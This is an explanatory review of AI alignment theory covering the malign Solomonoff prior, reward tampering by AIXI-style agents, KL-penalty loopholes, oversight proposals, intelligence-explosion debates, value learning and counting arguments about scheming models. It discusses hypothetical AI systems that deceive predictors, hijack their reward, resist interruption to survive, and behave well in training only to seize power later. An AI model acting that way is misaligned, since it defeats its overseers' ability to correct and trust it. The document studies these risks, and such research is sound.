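In 2016 Paul Christiano argued that the Solomonoff prior is "malign", because some of its hypotheses contain agents who could manipulate whoever uses the prior. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) explains the argument in detail.

Some short programs simulate whole universes. Conway's Game of Life, for example, simulates a grid of cells that turn on and off depending on their neighbours. Intelligent beings might evolve in such a universe, discover its simple laws, and realise that the program simulating it is one of the hypotheses in somebody else's Solomonoff prior. They could then arrange for the cells that the program prints to match that person's data. After many correct predictions, they could make a false one just before an important decision, to get the outcome they want.

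Xu argues that a program that predicts well and then deceives need not be longer than one that only predicts well. In Xu's account, the deceptive program contains only the laws of a simulated universe with beings in it, the universe's starting pattern and a rule for reading its output. The beings' decision to deceive follows from these, so it adds nothing to the program's length.

Two hypotheses that have made the same predictions so far keep the ratio of their prior weights, so the one with the shorter program has more weight. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) compares a direct hypothesis with a simulated one. The direct program simulates the predictor's universe and picks out the predictor's sensor. The other program simulates a universe containing beings who choose which universe to imitate and which predictor in it. Specifying the laws of the predictor's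 universe takes about as many bits under both hypotheses, since the beings have to select it from all the universes they might imitate. The comparison therefore depends on whether it takes more bits to specify the laws of the beings' own universe or the location of the sensor.

Locating a sensor takes roughly 200 bits: about 76 to pick one star out of 10²³, 59 to pick one second out of 14 billion years, and 62 to pick one square centimetre of the Earth's surface. Describing how the sensor turns light into data takes additional bits. The beings can skip most of this because they care only about places where someone uses the prior for an important decision. If the predictor's universe contains a million such decisions, choosing one takes 20 bits.

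Xu guesses that it takes about 16 bytes, or 128 bits, to specify a Game of Life universe containing intelligent beings and a rule for reading its output, but considers anything from 10 to 1,000 bytes reasonable.

| Bits needed for | Direct hypothesis | Simulated, Xu's guess | Simulated, top of Xu's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| The beings' universe and output rule | 0 | 128 | 8,000 |
| Finding the predictor | 200 | 20 | 20 |
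| **Total** | **200** | **148** | **8,020** |

With Xu's guess, the simulated hypothesis has 2⁵² times the weight of the direct one, so the beings can control the predictor's output. At the top of the range, the simulated hypothesis has almost no weight. Nobody knows these lengths well enough to say which case is right.

Xu instead compares the information needed to specify a universe with the information that someone is using a particular version of the prior for an important decision. He estimates the latter at a megabyte (8 million bits) or more, so even a universe that takes 8,000 bits to specify would be small by comparison. But if the predictor's universe is deterministic, most of that information follows from its laws, its starting state and the sensor's location, so the direct hypothesis doesn't have to specify it separately.

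All these lengths also depend on the universal machine. We could design a machine on which a hypothesis of this kind dominates, or one that gives the true source a one-bit program, so the claim is interesting only for machines someone might reasonably choose. Xu expects the beings to exploit this dependence by ignoring everyone whose machine gives the beings' universe a long program. He guesses that this leaves between one universe in a million and one in a billion, which would save the beings another 20 to 30 bits.

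The convergence theorem doesn't remove the danger. If a 1,000-bit program generates the data, the predictor makes at most 1,000 errors, but one error could be enough if it leads to an irreversible decision. Wyeth points out that the simulated hypothesis loses weight whenever it predicts an intervention that doesn't happen. Moments with short descriptions also become rarer over time, so the predictor should eventually learn that nobody is interfering, though this may take many years.

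### What the simulated beings would have to compute

In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument?*, the blogger nostalgebraist doubts that the beings could do the necessary calculations. No program can compute the Solomonoff prior, so they could at most simulate people who use a computable substitute. If the substitute includes the beings' own universe among its programs, they would have to simulate themselves. Such a simulation always runs slower than the original, so it would reach the moment when someone reads their output long after that moment had passed. A practical substitute would also favour fast programs, and a program that has to simulate a universe before it can predict anything is extremely slow.

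A commenter replies that manipulation doesn't require an exact simulation. For example, if a government has ten expert advisers, one of them can guess how it decides whom to trust without building a copy of it. nostalgebraist answers that in a system that refers to itself, even a small approximation error can change the outcome completely. The commenter is right that guessing could work, but if the beings guess the necessary details correctly only one time in a thousand, their hypothesis loses about ten bits.

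They also can't observe which of their cells the program prints. Xu suggests they would try the simplest possibilities, several at once if necessary.

### Bounded predictors and trained networks

A bounded version of Solomonoff induction mixes only programs below some length and running time. In the discussion of Wyeth's post, one commenter notes that it keeps the usual guarantee: its total loss exceeds that of any K-bit program within the limits by at most about K bits. Another replies that a program with goals of its own could predict well nearly all the time and choose its rare errors carefully. The guarantee allows this, because giving the true outcome a probability of only 1/1,000 adds about ten bits of loss. Compared with a 1,000-bit program, the mixture can lose about 1,000 extra bits, which is enough for many such errors.

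Time limits exclude most simulated universes. The speed prior, which Xu discusses as a possible remedy, also penalises a program by the logarithm of its running time, so a program that runs for 10⁵⁰ steps incurs a penalty of about 166 bits. But a direct simulation of our own universe incurs at least the same penalty if it takes as long. The programs that remain are efficient shortcuts, and the problem persists only if one of them is a capable reasoner with goals. Xu credits Evan Hubinger with an argument that this could happen, because a fast program may work by searching for another program, and the program it finds may be harmful.

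Vanessa Kosoy, in a review of Xu's post, argues that the problem doesn't depend on Solomonoff induction. She thinks any predictor is vulnerable if it prefers simple explanations, can reason about which universes are likely to contain simulators, and has hypotheses that refer directly to its own inputs. Such a predictor has to explain why its inputs come from this particular sensor, and "somebody is simulating this sensor" is a simple explanation. Wyeth came to take the argument more seriously for a similar reason. Solomonoff induction doesn't predict that it is running on a computer, whereas people know that anything that reasons about our universe is part of it.

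Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, also makes the argument without relying on the Solomonoff prior. He imagines an AI oracle that people ask whether to fight a war. The oracle reasons that simulated oracles probably outnumber real ones and that the simulators will reward the answer they prefer, so it gives that answer. Matolcsi thinks the question is as much at fault as the oracle. People care far more about a decision's results in the real world than in a short simulation, so they should have asked about expected value instead of probability.

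A trained network has this problem only if it reasons in a similar way. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) warns that a network that learned a very general search over explanations for its data would, as a side effect, consider the possibility that the data came from a simulation. A network that learned only narrower methods might never consider that possibility.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues (2025) defend a proposed predictor whose hypotheses are causal networks. They calculate that ten extra bits of "agentic instructions" would reduce a hypothesis's prior weight by a factor of 1,024, and they expect those instructions to also make its predictions worse. The reduction in prior weight applies to agents that somebody writes into a hypothesis, but not to agents that evolve from simple laws. The loss of accuracy doesn't apply to an agent that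 predicts accurately until the crucial moment. A better defence might be that causal models of this kind cannot contain a whole simulated universe.

Wyeth guesses that the Solomonoff prior probably isn't malign "in practice", and Matolcsi expects the issue not to matter in the intermediate term. For bounded systems, the concern is now about predictors sophisticated enough to reason about their own place in the world, and a preference for short programs is no longer enough to support the argument.

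### Taking control of the reward

AIXI maximises a reward signal, which is supposed to represent what its designers want. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) give an agent modelled on AIXI a "delusion box" that can change its inputs before they reach it. They also make the agent's code part of the environment, so the environment can alter the code. Once an agent has set its own reward to the maximum, it can gain more only by lasting longer. Ring and Orseau find that, under reasonable circumstances, it behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to survive. Of the agents they study, only the one that seeks knowledge behaves completely as expected, presumably because it can't learn anything from inputs it has written itself.

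*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) extends the argument beyond AIXI. In its example, a box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how well the world is going, and a camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. The agent could conclude either that its goal is a high number on the box or that its goal is a high number in front of the camera. Its observations so far fit both hypotheses, but it can test them by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera.

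If honest work earns 0.6 per step and a failed test forfeits one step's reward, a patient agent should run the test even if it thinks the test will probably fail. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, testing is worth p + (1 − p) × 0.594, where p is the probability the agent assigns to the camera hypothesis. This exceeds 0.6 whenever p is above about 1.5 per cent. An agent that maximises only the next reward would run the test only if p were above 60 per cent.

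After a successful test, the agent has a reason to protect the camera from anyone who might remove the paper. It can always use more energy to make an interruption slightly less likely, so the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* says it would outcompete people for the resources they need to grow food. *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article in The Conversation by two of the research paper's authors, concludes that humans would probably not survive the deployment of a sufficiently advanced agent of this type.

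The argument rests on six assumptions.

| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| The agent is at least as good as people at thinking of hypotheses about its environment | Broad learning, at a human level |
| It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts on them | Competent planning |
| It has no strong bias towards the hypothesis its designers intended | A suitable inductive bias |
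| Testing the two hypotheses is cheap | A fact about the environment |
| If no theoretical argument rules out taking control of the reward, some available actions can probably achieve it | A rich set of actions |
| The agent can probably beat weaker opponents if winning is possible | Competent planning |

None of these arguments requires a universal learner. The third comes closest, because under a Solomonoff-style prior both hypotheses have positive weight and their programs differ in length by relatively few bits. A trained system could have a much stronger bias toward either hypothesis.

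Universality doesn't guarantee tampering either. AIXI can stop exploring too soon, and with a dogmatic prior it might never cover the camera. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) nonetheless states that AIXI eventually hijacks its reward, and it proposes an agent that earns rewards only while sealed in a room with a human operator, so that it gains nothing from power outside the room. Like AIXI, this agent is well defined but impractical to run.

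For systems that people train, the main objection is that the system may not pursue reward. Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* discusses this objection. During training, reward determines how the weights change, and a network that never tampered in training was never rewarded for it. It might have learned to value honest work, or something else that happened to go with reward. The objection doesn't apply to AIXI, which maximises expected reward by definition. The tampering argument still applies to a bounded system if training produces a planner that models the source of its reward and aims to get more of it. Whether training tends to produce such planners is an empirical question.

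Several remedies change what the agent maximises. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Bill Hibbard proposes a utility function over the agent's model of the world, so that the agent gains nothing by covering its camera. This requires an accurate model, but he points out that an agent without one has simpler problems. For example, it might shoot itself because it mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) analyses when an agent has an incentive to tamper. Cohen and colleagues consider myopia, imitation, risk aversion and learning goals from human behaviour, and have concerns about each.

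### Other goals in place of reward

Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. AIXI's definition seems to support this, since we can replace the sum of rewards in its formula with another quantity without changing the rest.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* makes this replacement precise. Wyeth and Hutter let the agent maximise any continuous utility function over its whole history of actions and percepts, and prove that an optimal policy always exists. Continuity roughly means that a long enough opening stretch of a history nearly determines its utility. Without continuity, there may be no best policy. Suppose an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step t has utility 1 − 1/t. Waiting one more step before pressing is always better, but never pressing has utility 0.

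We also have to decide what happens when a hypothesis stops making predictions. In one of their examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 1. A risky action gives 2, but each time there is a probability of 1/2 that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. If the rewards have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, always playing safe is worth 1. Always taking the risk is worth 2/3 if the end of the interaction means death, with no further reward. If it means only that the hypothesis has nothing more to predict, and the agent assumes the lowest possible reward of 1 from then on, always taking the risk is worth 4/3. How we interpret the missing probability can therefore reverse the agent's choice, even though the rewards are the same.

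The theorem shows that competent planning doesn't logically imply good goals, at least for goals of this kind. We can see this without a universal learner, because a chess program that searches for the best move will play just as skilfully to lose if we reverse the sign of its evaluation function.

The existence proof is a good answer to the claim that a superintelligent system would have to be benevolent, but it doesn't establish how likely a particular training method is to produce one that isn't. AIXI and the chess program are designed with the goal as a separate part, whereas gradient descent shapes a network's abilities and goals together, from the same data. Training on human text might make some combinations of abilities and goals common and others very rare.

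Wyeth and Hutter are interested in goals other than reward partly because they consider it arguable that AIXI would seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards those creators chose. They think a utility function that users can specify might be better for alignment, although someone would still have to specify the right one.

### Staying close to a model of people

Another way to restrain an agent is to penalise it for behaving differently from people. Developers of language models commonly train a network to predict human text, then improve it with reinforcement learning while penalising it for moving too far from the original network. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell argued in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024) that this penalty may fail when the original is a Bayesian imitator, because the imitator is uncertain about what people would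 do in new situations.

The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log₂(q/p) over the agent's own behaviour, where q is the probability the agent gives to a series of actions and p is the probability the imitator gives to it. If p is at least one millionth of q for every series, the divergence is at most about 20 bits, however long the series is.

Suppose an imitator has watched someone answer letters for a year without a leap day. One hypothesis is that the person will continue as before. Another is that they will do so until the first 29 February and send only blank replies from then on. If the second hypothesis takes 20 more bits to describe, it starts with about a millionth of the first one's weight. Both make the same predictions until 29 February, so their relative weights are unchanged when the day arrives. An agent with a total budget of slightly more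 than 20 bits can then send blank replies forever.

The real person might have only a 2^(−1000) chance of giving endless blank replies. If we could measure the agent's divergence from the person, a budget of 20 bits would limit the agent's probability of giving such replies to about 2 per cent. The actual constraint is weak because it measures divergence from the imitator instead.

Simplicity matters here because the amount of the budget that a series of actions uses depends on the length of its description, and a long, elaborate series can have a short description, such as "do whatever maximises this reward". In the formal result, the budget an agent needs to act almost optimally after an unprecedented event depends mainly on the complexity of the event and of the reward. More data doesn't solve the problem permanently, because simple events, such as the thousandth letter or the ten-thousandth,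 keep happening for the first time.

A bounded imitator may be less exposed to this problem. Solomonoff-style hypotheses can include perfect planning however much computing time it takes, but a network can give a high probability to a brilliant plan only if it can produce much of that plan itself. Blank or repetitive replies are a more plausible failure for a network because they are both simple and easy to compute. Cohen and his co-authors fine-tuned a language model and found evidence that their result is relevant in practice, though they considered the systems of 2024 too weak to show the predicted failure exactly.

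Their alternative is a more cautious imitator. It assigns each action the lowest probability assigned by any sufficiently plausible hypothesis, and asks a person for help with the remaining probability. On 29 February, the hypothesis that the person will carry on as usual assigns almost no probability to blank replies, so the cautious imitator does too. The drawback is that it has to ask for help often while it is still learning.

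### Overseers that know what a system knows

Christiano's proposals for supervising advanced AI assume a different kind of universality, that of the overseer. In iterated amplification, a person with help from many copies of an AI system trains the next, more capable system. In debate, which Christiano proposed with Geoffrey Irving and Dario Amodei in 2018, two systems argue in front of a human judge. Both methods could fail if the system has relevant knowledge that its overseer lacks.

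Suppose a system recommends a cheap supplier and has worked out that the supplier's parts will fail after two years. An overseer who doesn't know this might rate the recommendation 0.9 instead of 0.1. Training would then make similar recommendations more likely, even though the overseer rated honestly.

In 2019 Christiano defined a property, ascription universality, that would prevent this. Roughly, an overseer has it if learning the beliefs of any computation in some class would not change the overseer's own beliefs, whichever reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to the computation is used. In the example, an overseer with this property would already expect the parts to fail. Christiano called the definition preliminary, and it depends on what counts as a reasonable way to ascribe beliefs to a program.

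Because the argument is about bounded computation, the overseer only has to know more than computations simpler than itself. Putnam's proof doesn't rule out such an overseer, just as it doesn't rule out a learner that matches every 20-bit program by using more resources than any of them. But unlike a forecaster, which can compare its rivals' records after each outcome, an overseer may have to judge a plan before anyone sees the result, so it needs to find out what the system knows by examining how the system works.

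This may be difficult even with far more computing power than the system uses. Suppose someone uses a year of computing time to find the factors of a large number and builds them into a program that runs in an instant. An overseer who can read the program will easily find the factors if they appear in plain digits. If they are spread across millions of network weights, the overseer might have to repeat the year's search. Christiano hopes that the overseer's help can grow along with the system, so that at each stage the overseer has access to whatever the training process discovered. This approach also requires that people can break any useful line of reasoning into steps they understand, and there is no general proof that they can.

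## Alignment arguments that appeal to no-free-lunch results

Other arguments about advanced AI start from the opposite fact, that no learner succeeds on every problem, or from the average-case theorem's equal weighting. Some conclusions are reassuring and others are alarming.

### Chollet against an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion would begin with an AI slightly better than people at designing AI. That AI would design a better one, which would design a better one still, until machines were far more intelligent than people. François Chollet argued in a 2017 essay that this is impossible. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) answered the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

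1. By the no-free-lunch theorem, no problem-solving algorithm can beat random chance across all possible problems.
2. Intelligence is therefore always specialised. An octopus is good at being an octopus, and a human is good at being human.
3. Intelligence also depends on a body, an upbringing and a culture, so nobody can raise it without limit by improving the brain alone.
4. Systems that improve themselves, such as science, run into bottlenecks and make roughly linear progress.
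5. AI that helps to design AI will therefore continue the gradual progress that civilisation is already making.

The first premise is true of the uniform average, but Yudkowsky, like earlier critics of that average, replies that sequences are not all equally likely in our world. AISafety.info, a site that explains AI risk to newcomers, similarly argues that a general AI has to perform well only in our universe.

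Yudkowsky's example compares Laplace's rule of succession with a specialist that always gives heads a probability of 73 per cent. If the coin does land heads 73 per cent of the time, the specialist's expected log loss over 200 flips is only about three bits lower than that of Laplace's rule. If the coin lands heads 7 per cent of the time, the specialist's expected loss is about 280 bits higher. A person is more general still, because Laplace's rule learns only frequencies and a person will also notice that HTTHTTHTT repeats.

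The second premise doesn't follow from the first in any sense that matters here. Humans are specialised compared with an imaginary learner that copes with every sequence, but their abilities are still broad enough to include walking on the Moon. Goldfeder and colleagues' more recent argument against general intelligence relies on the same faulty inference.

To support the third premise, Chollet imagines a newborn human brain in the body of an octopus and doubts that it would survive for more than a few days. Yudkowsky answers that the brain's control of movement might be like Laplace's rule with 72 heads and 26 tails already counted. Such a learner starts by giving heads a probability of 73 per cent. If the true frequency is 7 per cent, its forecast falls to 13 per cent after a thousand flips and below 8 per cent after ten thousand, so it approaches the true frequency despite its strong initial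 bias. Whether the motor cortex is like this or like the fixed specialist is a question for biology. Every learner needs some experience of a new problem, but no theorem implies that it needs a lot.

The theorems also don't determine how fast systems improve. They compare learners that have seen the same number of examples, and they contain no term for how long one system takes to design its successor. They are all consistent with redesigns that speed up, keep a steady pace or slow down. Suppose the first redesign takes a year. Ten redesigns then take just under two years if each takes half as long as the one before, ten years if each takes a year, and about 26 years if each takes 20 per cent longer than the last.

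Chollet's fourth premise, which is about speed, is the better part of his case because it doesn't depend on the theorem. He observes that physics advanced about as much between 1900 and 1950 as between 1950 and 2000, and that researchers need more and more training to reach the frontier. Yudkowsky broadly agrees about recent science but blames human institutions, and he points to the world economy as a self-improving system that has grown exponentially. The economy is a weak counterexample because steady exponential growth is not an explosion, and part of it came from population growth.

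Yudkowsky's other main example is AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself Go in three days and surpassed everything people had learned about the game. But the rules of Go let a program test any idea instantly and at almost no cost, while a new AI design may need an expensive training run. Yudkowsky allows for this when he guesses that if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster, progress might speed up by a factor of only 50, because experiments would hold them back. The two agree that bottlenecks exist but disagree about how much they limit progress.

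*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* dismisses the existing theorems as uninteresting, because we only need systems that do well in most environments, but asks whether extending intelligence to new areas might be very hard in practice. If it is, there would still be a serious obstacle to generality, but that claim differs from Chollet's first premise and would need its own evidence.

### Inferring values from behaviour

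One proposal for alignment, called inverse reinforcement learning, is to have an AI infer what people want from what they do. Most versions assume that people choose well, apart from random slips, but people also make systematic mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an AI could infer if it did not know in advance how rational people are.

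Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function and a planner. The reward function gives the value of each action in each situation, and the planner turns that reward function into behaviour, mistakes included. The AI has access only to the behaviour. To make its task as easy as possible, they assume that it already has complete, accurate information about what the person would do in every situation.

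Suppose a café customer always orders coffee on cold days and lemonade on warm days. At least three pairs fit.

| Planner | Reward for coffee when cold or lemonade when warm | Reward for the other drink | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Coffee when cold, lemonade when warm |
| Anti-rational: picks the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Coffee when cold, lemonade when warm |
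| Indifferent: follows a fixed habit | 0 | 0 | Coffee when cold, lemonade when warm |

On a cold day, a robot that accepted the first pair would bring the customer coffee. A robot that accepted the second would bring lemonade, because it would assume the customer had been making the worst choice every time. Under the third, it wouldn't matter what the robot brought. Observing more orders can't show which pair is correct, because all three predict the same orders. The fixed habit also produces the same orders whatever the reward function is, so any reward function is compatible with any behaviour.

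Armstrong and Mindermann add that, whatever the AI then does, its shortfall under some reward function will be at least half the worst possible. In the café, the AI can limit its shortfall to half by tossing a coin to choose between the drinks.

So far the result resembles other no-free-lunch theorems, but the usual solution to those, a preference for simple hypotheses, doesn't work here. Applying a planner to its reward function produces the behaviour, so no pair can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself. The pairs in the table are barely longer than that description, because they just add a line such as "whatever this person does has a reward of 1, and the person picks the highest reward".

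None of the three pairs is what we want for a real person. The rational pair seems sensible in the café example, but under it every mistake counts as a preference, so someone who keeps forgetting an umbrella must enjoy getting wet. The intended pair has to specify which choices are mistakes and how large they are. In one experiment Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human error would contain a vast number of such details.

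Suppose, using invented numbers, that a person's behaviour takes a million bits to describe, the extra line takes 100, and the record of mistakes takes 10,000. A simplicity prior then favours each of the three unwanted pairs over the intended one by a factor of 2⁹⁹⁰⁰.

The weakest step is the claim that the intended pair is longer. Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture and support it with evidence that judgments of rationality vary between cultures, between people, and even with the order of the questions. The claim may be wrong, because people do have goals and do plan, so the shortest description of their behaviour may already contain the intended planner and reward function. Even then, the intended pair would at best tie for shortest, since a program could compute the behaviour that way and relabel the result as a fixed habit with almost no extra code. The intended pair's mirror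 image would also be about as short, because a program that looks for the lowest number is no longer than one that looks for the highest.

A strange enough universal machine could give the intended pair a one-bit program. Whoever chose that machine would have to know the answer already.

An assumption about people does help. A common one is that they are noisily rational, meaning they choose each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. If a customer orders coffee 88 per cent of the time and lemonade 12 per cent, this assumption implies that coffee is worth about two units more than lemonade, and it rules out the anti-rational reading. But it still makes repeated mistakes look like preferences. Owain Evans and colleagues instead built in particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, and inferred them together with the preferences. Another approach starts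 with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit the behaviour of a systematically irrational agent.

Armstrong and Mindermann call such additions normative assumptions, and emphasise that observation alone can't supply them. People must already use some, because they constantly judge what others want and often agree. The theorem therefore rules out learning values from behaviour alone, but still allows value learning if somebody chooses the assumptions. It is also harsher than the earlier theorems in one respect. A forecaster with a bad prior usually discovers the problem as data arrive, whereas an AI with the wrong assumption about human error could predict people perfectly forever and still act on the wrong values.

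### Counting possible schemers

A model might behave well in training only to gain power later for itself or other AI systems. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) calls such a model a schemer. Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at about 25 per cent for advanced models trained with methods like those of 2023, but says this estimate is intuitive. One of the arguments Carlsmith discusses for expecting schemers relies on counting.

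1. The model plans towards goals and understands that it is in training.
2. Nearly any long-term goal would give such a model a reason to earn high reward now, so that training leaves the goal alone and the model can pursue it later.
3. A model that earns high reward without scheming needs a much more specific goal, such as doing the task that the training rewards.
4. There are therefore more possible schemers than non-schemers that earn high reward.
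5. Other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

Carlsmith doubts parts of the second premise. Training keeps adjusting a model even while it pretends to cooperate, so the goal it is trying to protect may change anyway, especially if its goals and abilities are not separate in its weights. The model must also expect to have enough power later to make the plan worthwhile.

Carlsmith prefers a vaguer version of the argument, in which the many ways to be a schemer are only a reason to take the possibility of scheming seriously. If all we know is that Bob ate out in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one, it would be odd to be confident that he didn't eat Chinese food.

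In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope dispute the step from the fourth line to the fifth by applying the same reasoning to a network that learns to add numbers of up to four digits from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers to each. Of all the functions that fit the 992 examples, fewer than one in 10^(180,000,000) gets even half of the other problems right. Networks trained on this task do generalise, although the counting argument implies that they should memorise their examples and fail on everything else.

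Neural networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new cases. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do this, and got some that were nearly perfect on the training data and no better than chance elsewhere. Ordinary training avoids such networks, even though many of them had weights close to those of a network it had found, which got 98.5 per cent of new cases right.

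Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to every possibility when we have no reason to favour any. The probabilities it gives depend on how we divide up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside it. The question has no single answer until we specify how the chord is drawn. The probability is 1/3 if we pick the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if we pick the chord's midpoint at random from the whole disc.

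### Counting programs instead of functions

In the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, Evan Hubinger and others reply that the parody should instead be based on counting the programs that compute each function, and that a simple function has far more such programs than a complex one.

Suppose a program is 20,000 bits long and can ignore everything after its working part. A table of the 992 answers takes about 14,200 bits, leaving 5,800 free. If a general rule for addition takes 1,000 bits, it leaves 19,000 free, so about 2¹³²⁰⁰ times as many programs implement the rule as the table. Counting programs this way is the same as weighting functions by description length, as in the Solomonoff prior, and it correctly predicts that the network will learn to add.

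The corrected count doesn't settle whether models will scheme. Suppose the intended goal takes g bits to specify, and the additional reasoning that scheming requires takes s bits. If nearly any goal will do for a schemer, its program can leave the g bits free but has to fix the s bits. Schemers then outnumber non-schemers by a factor of about 2^(g−s). If g = 100 and s = 30, there are about 2⁷⁰ schemers for every non-schemer, but if g = 20 and s = 50, there are about a billion non-schemers for every schemer.

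Nobody has measured s or g, but there are reasons to think both are small. A capable planner that understands its training already has most of what it needs to scheme, so s may be low. But a model trained on human writing may already represent what people want. A short pointer to that representation could then serve as its goal, which would make g low too.

The formula also assumes that a model has something like a goal stored separately from the machinery that pursues it. Belrose and Pope think training is unlikely to produce this, because a network that can pursue any goal has to keep a lot of information it never needs for its actual task. They see a "goal" as our summary of many learned habits, so in their view there is no list of goals to draw from. Carlsmith agrees that real networks are probably messy in this way but thinks training could still produce schemers.

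### Which prior does training implement?

Both sides now need to know what gradient descent favours, and the candidates give different answers.

| What gets equal or greater weight | Addition from 992 examples | Scheming |
|---|---|---|
| All functions that fit the data, equally | Memorises | Likely, if most of the functions are schemers |
| Functions with short programs | Learns to add | Depends on whether g exceeds s |
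| Functions with short, fast programs | Learns to add | Less likely, because a schemer has to do extra reasoning |
| Whatever gradient descent actually finds | Learns to add | Unknown |

The difference between short programs and fast ones could be important, because a schemer has to keep track of both what is true and what it should appear to believe, which takes computing time on every task. The Solomonoff prior does not account for this extra computation, which matters for a real network.

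Belrose and Pope offer more direct reasons to think that training disfavours schemers. Deep networks behave much like collections of shallower ones, which would make long chains of reasoning difficult. They also prefer functions whose outputs change gradually with their inputs, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour abruptly when it sees a chance to escape. Belrose and Pope put the probability of spontaneous scheming at 0.1 per cent or less. These are the right kind of reasons, but they don't support so low an estimate. Language models already change their answers completely when someone adds the word "not", and they can carry a long chain of reasoning across many tokens by writing down the steps.

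Success at generalising isn't strong evidence against scheming either. Unlike a network that memorised its examples, a schemer follows a consistent rule. It pursues the same goal in training and afterwards, and behaves differently because its opportunities have changed. A bias towards consistent rules could therefore favour a schemer or a model that isn't scheming.

An experiment by Lauro Langosco and colleagues is more relevant because it concerns goals. They trained an agent on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to go right rather than to look for the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training games was enough to fix this. A huge number of odd goals would also have fitted the new games, but the agent learned the intended one. This is good evidence against the simple claim that training can't select a goal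 because too many goals fit. However, the agent had no representation of being in training, so it could not have schemed.

More recent work has narrowed the question but not answered it. Mingard and colleagues' 2025 results on simplicity bias are evidence against a uniform prior, but the small networks they studied have no goals. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* accepts that counting gives some evidence, but less the further the count departs from how people train these systems. One commenter replies that, of all the weight settings of a very large network that produce a superintelligence, only a tiny fraction would be friendly. The post's author answers that, of all the possible DNA sequences for an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a tiny fraction would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. We don't know whether training can produce friendliness as easily.

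All three arguments need a premise about the actual world or a learner's actual bias that no theorem supplies. Chollet's argument needs a premise about how quickly the returns to AI research diminish, value learning needs one about which human choices are mistakes, and a forecast of scheming needs one about which goals gradient descent favours in a model that understands its own training.
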